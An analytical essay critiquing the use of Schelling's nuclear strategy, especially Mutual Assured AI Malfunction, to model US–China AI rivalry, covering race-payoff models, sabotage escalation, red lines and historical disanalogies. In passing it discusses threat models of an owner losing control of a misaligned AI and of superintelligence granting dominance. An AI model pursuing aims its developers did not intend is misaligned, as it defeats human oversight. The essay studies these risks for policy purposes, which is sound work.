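# Critiques of applying Schelling's nuclear strategy to rivalry over advanced AI

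## What Schelling's nuclear strategy assumes and how it was applied to AI

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, studied how adversaries bargain through threats, promises and tacit understandings. His main example was the Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, but only by risking their own destruction. More recently, some strategists have applied his ideas to the rivalry between states, and the companies inside them, over advanced artificial intelligence. Critics reply that the comparison fails because AI, unlike a bomb, has uses across the whole economy, is built by private firms, is hard for rivals to track, and may act on its own.

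Much of the dispute conflates Schelling's general theory of bargaining, the nuclear doctrine that strategists and governments built partly on it, and the nuclear institutions that states set up. The doctrine's main idea is mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering the first attack. The institutions include the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The argument that inspectors could never audit an AI company as they audit a reactor is about the institutions and does not count against the theory of bargaining.

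### Bargaining between enemies

The theory starts from what Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called the mixed-motive game, in which the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, so that each gains from some coordination with its rival. Two nuclear powers in a dispute over Berlin, for example, want opposite outcomes there, but both want to avoid nuclear war. Schelling recalled in a later preface that John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had served in Britain's post-war Labour government, told him this idea had changed his thinking. Strachey had known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had thought they were separable.

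Deterrence means using a threat to keep a rival from doing something. Using a threat to make a rival do something, or stop what it is already doing, is compellence, the word Schelling chose in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The difference is who has to act. In Schelling's illustration, a driver parked across a road can sit still and leave another driver to decide whether to collide, while anyone who wants the parked car gone has to take the first step. American troops in West Germany deterred a Soviet advance by being there. Getting Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962 was compellence, and it took a naval blockade and a rising danger of war. Both kinds of threat must include a promise not to carry them out if the rival complies, since a rival that expects destruction either way has no reason to comply.

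Threats that would hurt the threatener are hard to believe. Schelling's remedy was commitment, a step that makes a threat or promise believable by binding a party to carry it out. A commitment works only if the other side can see it. Suppose a buyer is willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He now won't pay more than $16,000, because any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total. The American garrison in Europe worked in a similar way, as a "trip wire" that would involve the United States in a war there whether or not Washington still wanted to take part.

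Even so, no government could convincingly promise to start a nuclear war over a small provocation. It could instead make a threat that leaves something to chance, which is a threat to raise the risk of a disaster that neither side fully controls. If a man in a rowing boat says he will drown both passengers, he sounds like he is bluffing, but if he starts rocking the boat, his companion has reason to worry. Schelling saw limited war in Europe as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the odds of general war rising as the attacker moved from one to the next. The danger has to be real, because an opponent will not be swayed by an announcement that the risk has gone from 2 per cent to 7 per cent.

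Rivals also need limits at which to stop. A focal point is an outcome or limit that parties settle on without agreement because it stands out to both. Schelling tested this idea on what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. When told to meet a stranger somewhere in New York, with no chance to confer, a majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon. Another of his games is more relevant to international politics. Two players win money only if both say "heads" or both say "tails", but heads pays one of them more and tails pays the other more. Of the 22 players who stood to earn less from heads, 15 chose it anyway because they expected their partners to. The nuclear example of a focal point is "no nuclear weapons", a limit that two armies can both recognise in the middle of a war without communicating.

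### Why survivable forces calm a crisis

In a reciprocal fear of surprise attack, each side is tempted to strike first because it expects the other to be tempted too. For example, if a householder and a burglar meet and both have guns, each may shoot even though both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to rational players or only to frightened ones.

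The version in Schelling's 1960 book uses a small model. Each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, *h* if it makes a successful surprise attack, −*h* if it suffers one, and 0 if both attack at once. As long as *h* is below 1, peace is the best outcome for both. The model then adds a probability *P* that the other side attacks anyway, through error or madness. Attacking is then worth (1 − *P*)*h*, and waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, so waiting is better exactly when *P* is smaller than 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, both sides can still wait when each faces a 20 per cent chance of an irrational attack by the other, but both attack when that chance is 80 per cent.

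Schelling wanted to find out whether each side's fear gradually increases the other's. In this simple version of his model, it does not. Fear has no effect on the decision to attack until it passes a threshold, after which war is certain.

The value of *h* depends on how well each side's weapons would survive a surprise attack. If an attack would catch most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, *h* is close to 1 and a slight suspicion is enough to make both sides strike. At 0.9, a 10 per cent chance that the other side will attack is enough. If the enemy's forces could survive and retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability, going first gains little and both governments can wait out a false alarm.

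This led Schelling to conclusions that conflicted with ordinary disarmament. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. The attacker must fire just over 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 below that level, more than 800 against a force of 400, and more than 2,400 against a force of 800, because each doubling of the target force requires one more shot at each missile. A treaty that left both sides with very few missiles could therefore make cheating worthwhile. Schelling called the example greatly simplified and did not offer it as a case for arms races. But in the essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) could see a case for missile submarines on both sides, since they were hard to find, had little need to fire in a hurry and posed less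 of a threat to the other side's missiles.

Schelling saw arms control as cooperation between enemies. The definition that became standard comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which he wrote with Morton Halperin. As quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), it rests on a shared interest in avoiding a war neither side wants, holding down the costs and risks of arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Arms control does not have to reduce the number of weapons, a point Schelling also made in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961). It also does not require trust. Schelling pointed to the pause in nuclear testing then under way, which had no signed agreement and no inspection. Each side held back because it expected the other to resume testing if it did.

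### What the nuclear applications took for granted

Schelling openly assumed that his players calculate their advantages and do so consistently. He defended this assumption as fruitful for theory, but warned that the results might be either a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature of it. Other assumptions came from the nuclear subject matter, and his treatment of them varies a good deal.

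Schelling's main models have two known players, a simplification he relaxed a little. He noted that a third possible attacker weakens the original pair's reasons for standing down their alerts, and that a mischievous outsider might provoke a war between them with an act neither could attribute to anyone. In his later Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) considered Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. He hoped that even terrorists with a bomb would find it more useful for influence than for killing. But this was a hope about particular players, and he did not develop a theory for many players.

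Although a game theorist, Schelling did not assume that governments are unified, calm and in full control of their weapons. He wrote that a decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies happen to be complete and who holds delegated authority, and his "threat that leaves something to chance" works only if control is imperfect. In his Nobel lecture he remarked that the United States took until 1961 to learn how securely it must guard warheads against accident, theft and unauthorised use. He did assume that the weapons belonged to governments, and none of his examples includes a private company that owns an arsenal and sells access to it.

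Schelling stated that commitments must be clear to the other side, as must the limits that rivals observe without a treaty. Although he wanted intentions to be clear, he wanted some missile positions hidden, because an enemy who can locate a missile may be able to destroy it. He therefore worried that thorough inspection could undermine the forces that kept the peace. Whether AI progress allows even this limited visibility is a question for the historical comparison.

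Schelling examined the assumption of a recognisable threshold most closely. He imagined a contest in which people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if all their answers match. He predicted that people would settle on simple, all-or-nothing limits and that few would choose finely graded ones. The line depends on shared expectations rather than physics. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, he observed, the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional ones, yet the line held because everyone expected everyone else to treat nuclear weapons as different. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had wanted to get rid of this "taboo". Three decades later the Soviet Union fought and lost a war in Afghanistan without breaking it. Such a convention can also weaken, which is why opponents of the neutron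 bomb, a small weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, objected that it would blur the boundary.

Survivable retaliation is a premise of MAD, but Schelling treated it as a goal to work toward. Around 1960 he thought American bombers might well be vulnerable, and much of what he wrote on arms control is about making both sides' forces less vulnerable.

Schelling's nuclear strategy assumes that weapons have no aims of their own, though he never said so because he had no reason to. The element of chance in his nuclear examples comes from human error, faulty machinery and misread signals. His general theory of bargaining does include agents whose incentives differ from those of the people they represent, and he shows how a negotiator can gain by employing one. Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend, would therefore be a bigger problem for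 nuclear doctrine than for the theory of bargaining, although the agents Schelling discusses are people or firms whose incentives an opponent can work out.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) is the best-known attempt to model an AI strategy on nuclear strategy. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Its concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

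The threats are between the leading AI powers, with the United States and China as the main case. An attack may target a company's data centre, but the threat is directed at the state behind the company. The trigger is supposed to be a bid for "strategic monopoly", a lead so large that one state could dictate to the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents AI that carries out AI research without human help as the most likely route to such a lead. It gives the example of one such system working at 100 times human speed and copied 10,000 times, and notes that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. A rival has grounds for alarm either way, because the project's owner may dominate everyone if it succeeds, and everyone is in danger if the owner loses control of the AI.

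The response would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage that degrades a project without revealing who did it, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. The next stage would be physical strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these will probably not be needed. The last would be wider hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme, as a precedent for covert sabotage.

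They think states are already in this situation and that it requires no treaty. Data centres are large and fragile. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They think states should maintain the standoff by making the escalation ladder known in advance, building data centres away from cities, keeping advanced chips from terrorists and rogue regimes, and finding ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves consumers. Critics doubt that anyone can make that last distinction clearly enough.

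Hendrycks and colleagues draw an explicit parallel with MAD. In their account, an early pursuit of nuclear monopoly gave way to stalemate, and the superpowers then protected their shared vulnerability by restricting missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying data centres. MAIM would be an additional vulnerability alongside MAD, and they expect it to last only until states can verify what their rivals are doing.

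MAIM resembles MAD less closely than its name suggests. Under MAD, a state threatens to punish an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival's project from succeeding. Glenn Snyder, whose 1959 monograph Schelling cites, called the second approach deterrence by denial. If a government carries out a MAD threat, deterrence has already failed and revenge gains it nothing, which is why Schelling had to think so hard about commitment. A state that sabotages a rival's project, however, may get what it wanted. This makes the threat easier to believe, but it also gives the state a reason to act early, and much of the theoretical objection to MAIM starts from that incentive.

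MAD and MAIM also differ in what must stay exposed. Under MAD, populations are exposed and retaliatory weapons are safe, whereas MAIM depends on AI projects that nobody can protect. In Schelling's terms, MAIM's stability depends largely on whether a data centre is more like a city, a hostage that its enemy has no military reason to attack quickly, or a bomber on the runway, which its enemy has reason to destroy before it takes off. MAIM also involves compellence, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. This requires a rival to do something new, which Schelling thought was harder to achieve than deterring it from acting.

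The strategist they invoke in their introduction is Herman Kahn, who wrote about how a nuclear war might go. Many critics of such proposals likewise attack MAD, or simply "the nuclear analogy", without naming Schelling. His theory of bargaining covers more than nuclear weapons. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a retrospective note on his 1960 book, he listed strikes, price wars, blackmail, traffic jams and the discipline of children among its subjects. Showing that a data centre differs from a missile silo therefore does not undermine the theory. A critic would have to show that rivals in AI share no interest worth bargaining over, or that they cannot make threats, promises and limits clear to one another.

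## Theoretical arguments: whether an AI race has the incentives of a nuclear standoff

Under MAD, the more terrible a nuclear war would be, the less either side wants to start one. The finance scholar David Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in an AI race the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to go first, even though a misaligned system could ruin the country that deployed it along with everyone else.

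### A catastrophe that cancels out

In Tan's model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks. Deploying it costs *I*, and the prize is worth *V*. With probability π the AI is aligned, so that it does what its developers intended. The follower then gets a share *S* of the prize and the leader, who deployed first, keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π the AI is misaligned, and each side suffers a catastrophe that costs it *D*. Time spent on safety research raises π. The expected payoffs are:

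- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state wants to go first when the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. Setting the payoffs equal gives (1 − 2*S*)π*V* = *I*, so the racing threshold is *V* = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). When the prize *V* is worth more than this, each side wants to deploy before the other, however large *D* is.

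For a nuclear standoff, Tan lets π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and assumes that a state that does not strike is safe and gets zero. Striking first is then worthwhile only if π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* is above zero, so *V* must exceed (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. This threshold rises with *D*.

Suppose *I* is 1, the follower gets nothing, and π is 0.5. If the loss from the catastrophe rises from 10 to 100, the nuclear threshold rises from 12 to 102, but the AI threshold stays at 2.

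Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a state deploys despite a negative expected value. It runs from the racing threshold up to the value at which the prize is worth the risk, (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). In the example, the region runs from 2 to 12 when *D* is 10 and from 2 to 102 when *D* is 100, so a worse catastrophe widens it. (Tan's May 2026 draft subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.) With a prize of 5 and a catastrophe of 10, the leader expects to lose 3.5 and the follower 5. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would do better, getting zero, if nobody deployed.

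The incentive gets stronger if a state believes it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of alignment at 50 per cent and its rival's at 40, then with *D* at 10 its racing threshold falls from 2 to 0, so it would deploy for a prize of any value. In this version a larger catastrophe speeds up the race, and Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, could also speed it up.

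### Whether the rival will go ahead anyway

The two thresholds differ because Tan assumes that a nuclear power is safe if it waits, but that if a state waits in the AI race, its rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. The assumption about AI rules out joint restraint, the outcome Schelling cared most about.

The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal unless the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose the rival deploys with probability *P* if the first state waits, and nothing happens otherwise. With *S* at zero, waiting is the better choice whenever *P* is below 1 − (π*V* − *I*)/((1 − π)*D*). For a prize of 5 and a catastrophe of 10, a state should wait unless it thinks its rival is more than 70 per cent likely to deploy. With a catastrophe of 100, that threshold rises to 97 per cent.

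This is the same rule as in Schelling's model of surprise attack, where waiting is better when *P* is below 1 − *h*. Here *h* is the net gain from winning divided by the expected loss from the catastrophe. Schelling's players also attack if they are sure the other side will. Tan's result is a good objection to the doctrine that a horrible enough outcome deters by itself, but Schelling's general theory already covers it.

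*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A*, and the second gets *B*. If both move at the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of misalignment, misuse or war.

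Restraint is stable when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival stays cautious, before counting the risk. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, that gain is 2, and the country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay cautious** | 6 | 4 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

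When *c* is below 2, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is above 2, a country with a cautious rival does best to stay cautious too. Tan's cancellation appears only in the right-hand column, where the country incurs *c* whatever it does. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium however large *c* is, and two governments that both prefer restraint can still race because each expects the other to. With *c* at 5, a country should stay cautious as long as it thinks its rival is less than 60 per cent likely to accelerate. It most needs assurance about the other side, so Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification, meaning ways to check that a party is keeping an agreement.

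Their condition depends on what governments believe. A leadership that regards misalignment as science fiction has a small *c* and no reason to hold back. Another RAND model, presented in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), supports a similar conclusion. In the model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

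Tan responds to Abraham and colleagues that they model the decision to start a race, while his model assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. Their disagreement is therefore largely factual. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that no country is certain to race, and that a country which races makes its rival more likely to do so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still doubt that the two governments are racing. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. This evidence is enough to reject certainty about *P*, but not to show that *P* is low.

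More players make restraint harder. Tan notes that the catastrophe still cancels out between any two of them. Restraint also fails if even one goes ahead. If five rivals are each 80 per cent likely to hold back, and decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is about 33 per cent.

The other large assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. In the example, the racing threshold doubles to 4 if the follower gets a quarter of the prize and rises to 10 if it gets 40 per cent. With an even split, nobody has a reason to go first. The loser might keep a substantial share even without a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a small lead may not bring dominance and that a rival could steal the leader's model. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. Tan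 proposes that states agree in advance to share the gains, but this raises Schelling's problem of commitment, because a winner strong enough to dominate everyone could also break its promise.

### Sabotage as a threat

MAIM would reduce the incentive to race, since a state that expects its rivals to sabotage its project has less to gain from starting it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original proposal blurred the question of whether rivals would do this with the separate question of whether anyone should want them to.

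*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review by Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three steps. First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely, in Delaney's judgement). Second, it must carry out sabotage that delays the American effort by at least six months (60 per cent, given the first step). Third, the United States must back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent, given the first two). Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show that MAIM can fail at several points even if each step is more likely than not.

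The second step requires China to believe that it can attack American data centres without starting a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States could deter such an attack. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They also list features of MAD that MAIM lacks or may lack, such as clear attribution of an attack and retaliation that is almost certain to work.

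Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these are the wrong tests. They argue that MAIM is pre-emption, so it needs neither a retaliatory force nor a known culprit, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that governments routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that norms can change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. This rebuts the objection that MAIM is unlike MAD, but it does less to address the fear of escalation, because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both could. That risk makes the threat of covert sabotage more credible than the threat of a missile strike, but sabotage is also less likely to stop a project.

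*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, is mainly about how much sabotage would achieve. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges within its reach. Abecassis doubts that a delay would deter a state that believes world dominance or its own survival is at stake. A threat strong enough to deter such a state might have to extend to targets unrelated to AI, which would make it a threat of punishment and raise the risk of escalation.

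A related difficulty is that the target has little reason to comply. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, observe that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Schelling would have pointed out that a state with nothing to gain by complying may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

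Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race regardless, but say MAIM would still be useful. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave it less for research. Limited attacks would show the rival how seriously other states took the matter, and if it still refused to negotiate, they would know it was determined to race. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest aiming threats at the most dangerous methods. This is the best answer to Rehman and colleagues, because a state could give up those methods and keep the rest of its AI programme, but it works only if both sides can tell which methods are forbidden.

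### Where to draw the line

MAIM's defenders favour drawing the red line at fully automated AI research. The MIRI essay objects that this line is blurred and comes very late. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, whether or not its developers intended that, and such models become more helpful to researchers gradually. A state could approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Some people also expect automated research to advance too fast for outsiders to notice and respond.

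The essay also argues that hoping to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, because without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Where red lines are unclear, governments can clarify them through talks, and an early act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

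They are right that ambiguity can deter, and Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance depends on it. But their example of the American grid is less helpful than it looks, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, and only the response would be in doubt. With automated research, a government may not know whether it has crossed the line, or whether its rival thinks it has. Schelling expected rivals to settle on simple, all-or-nothing limits for much the same reason. The MIRI essay proposes drawing the line earlier, at things that are easier to observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That limit would work better as a focal point, but it would also hold back a lot of useful AI.

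### The incentive to act early

Blurred lines matter more because, under MAIM, a state may lose a great deal by waiting to be sure. Its rival might move its project underground or spread its training across many sites, so an attack that would work this year could fail next year. Since both sides' data centres are exposed, each also has reason to fear that the other is making the same calculation, which is close to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

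A third state makes the problem worse. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if they could neither disrupt nor steal the leading models. They argue that sabotage may deter without attribution, but an American government that cannot tell who attacked it might retaliate against China for something Russia did.

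Defenders of MAIM generally answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards early attacks, and that agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections would make such attacks less likely. This reply is strong if states are going to sabotage each other anyway, but it is weaker as a defence of deliberately keeping data centres vulnerable, which is the part of MAIM that states could choose not to adopt.

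Delaney, discussing MAIM as a recommendation, explains why people disagree about that choice. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept a considerable risk of war to get one, while someone who fears nuclear war most will not. In Delaney's account, those who want MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, while those who would rather see the United States win should harden both data centres and cybersecurity and threaten severe retaliation.

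### Resilience as the lesson of the Cold War

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War but take a different lesson from it. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The strategy aims to deter conflict and avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Mueller co-wrote the RAND commentary on MAIM, as did Michael Mazarr, whose *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

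This is closer than MAIM to what Schelling recommended around 1960. In the terms of his model, making data centres hard to disable lowers *h*, the gain from striking first. If a country could also defend itself against a rival that reached AGI first, coming second would be less frightening and the pressure to race would fall.

Nuclear submarines calmed the Cold War by protecting the power to retaliate, whereas a protected data centre might serve a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja had already warned that a secretive and heavily fortified race would invite panic. Schelling argued for submarines on both sides, but Frelinger and Mueller describe Rideout as a strategy for the United States. To be reassured, China would have to believe that the Americans were preparing to survive a setback and not to win. Even then, Rideout would not change the pace of development. In Tan's terms, it could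 raise *S*, the follower's share, but it would not directly raise π, the chance that the first system anyone deploys is aligned.

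## Historical comparison: a general-purpose technology, private builders and hidden progress

The formal models of an AI race assume that two governments are heading for one finish line and that both can tell when either crosses it. The early nuclear rivalry roughly fit this description, because governments owned the bombs, a country either had one or did not, and a test left traces that others could find. Critics who argue from history say AI differs in all three respects.

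### A technology that spreads

Schelling's limit of "no nuclear weapons" held because it was all-or-nothing. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has no such clear line. Having even a crude, outdated bomb transforms a country's position. The effect of AI, like that of electricity or the combustion engine, depends on how well the technology works, and countries differ by degrees. AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and many countries do without it, whereas doing without AI would be more like doing without electricity.

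Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no equivalent of bomb fuel. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. The closest thing in AI is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the best chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. The trained model is software. Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that export controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

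Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to make the fuel, which meant finding uranium and building reactors to turn it into plutonium. It did not test its first bomb until August 1949, four years after the first American test. By contrast, a thief who copies a trained AI model has the finished product, though running it still takes chips.

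Rivals can get many models without stealing them, because anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models took to match the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which used other tests, put the gap at about four months. Both figures exclude stronger models that companies have built but not released, so the gap to the true frontier is longer.

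Defenders of the nuclear comparison can answer that frontier AI still takes enormous amounts of computing power, most of it controlled by a few firms. Colin Kahl, writing in Foreign Affairs, put the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 per cent and the Chinese share at around 10. Despite this bottleneck, a Chinese company came within about three months of the best public models. This fits Horowitz and Kahn's more modest view that export controls give a government some time.

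Their argument is weaker against MAIM, which is about superintelligence. They accept that superintelligence could be all-or-nothing if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. They mainly criticize the proposal for an "IAEA for AI", and would rather build on bodies that set standards for technologies everyone has, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their case against copying a nuclear institution does not address Schelling's theory of bargaining.

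A general-purpose technology can upset even the nuclear balance. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that such technologies have often shifted power between states more than particular weapons have. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, which let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. They also imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so that the following decade brings a century's worth of progress. Such progress might expose missile submarines, and Schelling's idea of stability relied on nobody being able to find them.

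The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cited in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, has argued that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread and that a country's ability to absorb them often mattered more than its ability to invent them. If AI follows that pattern, the country that comes second keeps a large share of the benefits, and in Tan's model a larger share for the follower weakens the incentive to race. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, prefers to compare AI with the bomb rather than with electrification, because AI and the bomb both bring systemic risks and arrived before institutions were ready. But the two comparisons are compatible, since AI could spread like electricity while governments handle it as badly as they handled the early bomb.

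### Company heads and presidents

In Schelling's nuclear examples, governments own the weapons. Private companies did work on the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, but under contract to the US Army, which owned the plant and the plutonium it made. AI companies own their models and choose whether to sell access to a model, publish its weights or withhold it.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons thinks the analogy is helpful insofar as it draws attention to one person making a decision that could harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. But a launch could kill huge numbers of people within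 half an hour, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, when somebody uses it, for example, to attack a power grid or develop a biological weapon.

Gibbons quotes a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article on the problems with the nuclear analogy, by Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They find no nuclear equivalent of "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Schelling's arms control assumed that a government could stand its forces down, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

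Private ownership also complicates bargaining between states, because a rival threatens the government while a company makes the decisions. If Beijing threatens sabotage unless an American firm stops a project, the threat can work only if Washington can stop the firm or the firm gives in. Similarly, an American promise of restraint is credible only to the extent that Washington can control its companies.

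A recent case suggests how strong that hold is. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before the announcement, which named no algorithms and withheld their methods. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause, although the companies said they had restricted access to the findings.

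The companies acted independently. They made a discovery of obvious military value, then decided whom to tell and what to publish. A physicist who found something comparable at Los Alamos in 1944 would already have been working for the government. But the companies also went to Washington first, and the case does not show what would have happened if the government had given them an order instead of a request. Their staff and much of their equipment are in the United States, where a determined government has many ways to compel them.

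Some American officials want to go further. Gibbons notes that a congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. A state takeover would make the rivalry look more like the one Schelling described, but it would also give China more reason to think the United States was seeking dominance. China may not need a takeover of its own, since leading Chinese firms have close ties to their government and must assist it whenever it asks, as Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), also published by AI Frontiers. Beijing could therefore find it easier than Washington to enforce a bargain between the two countries at home.

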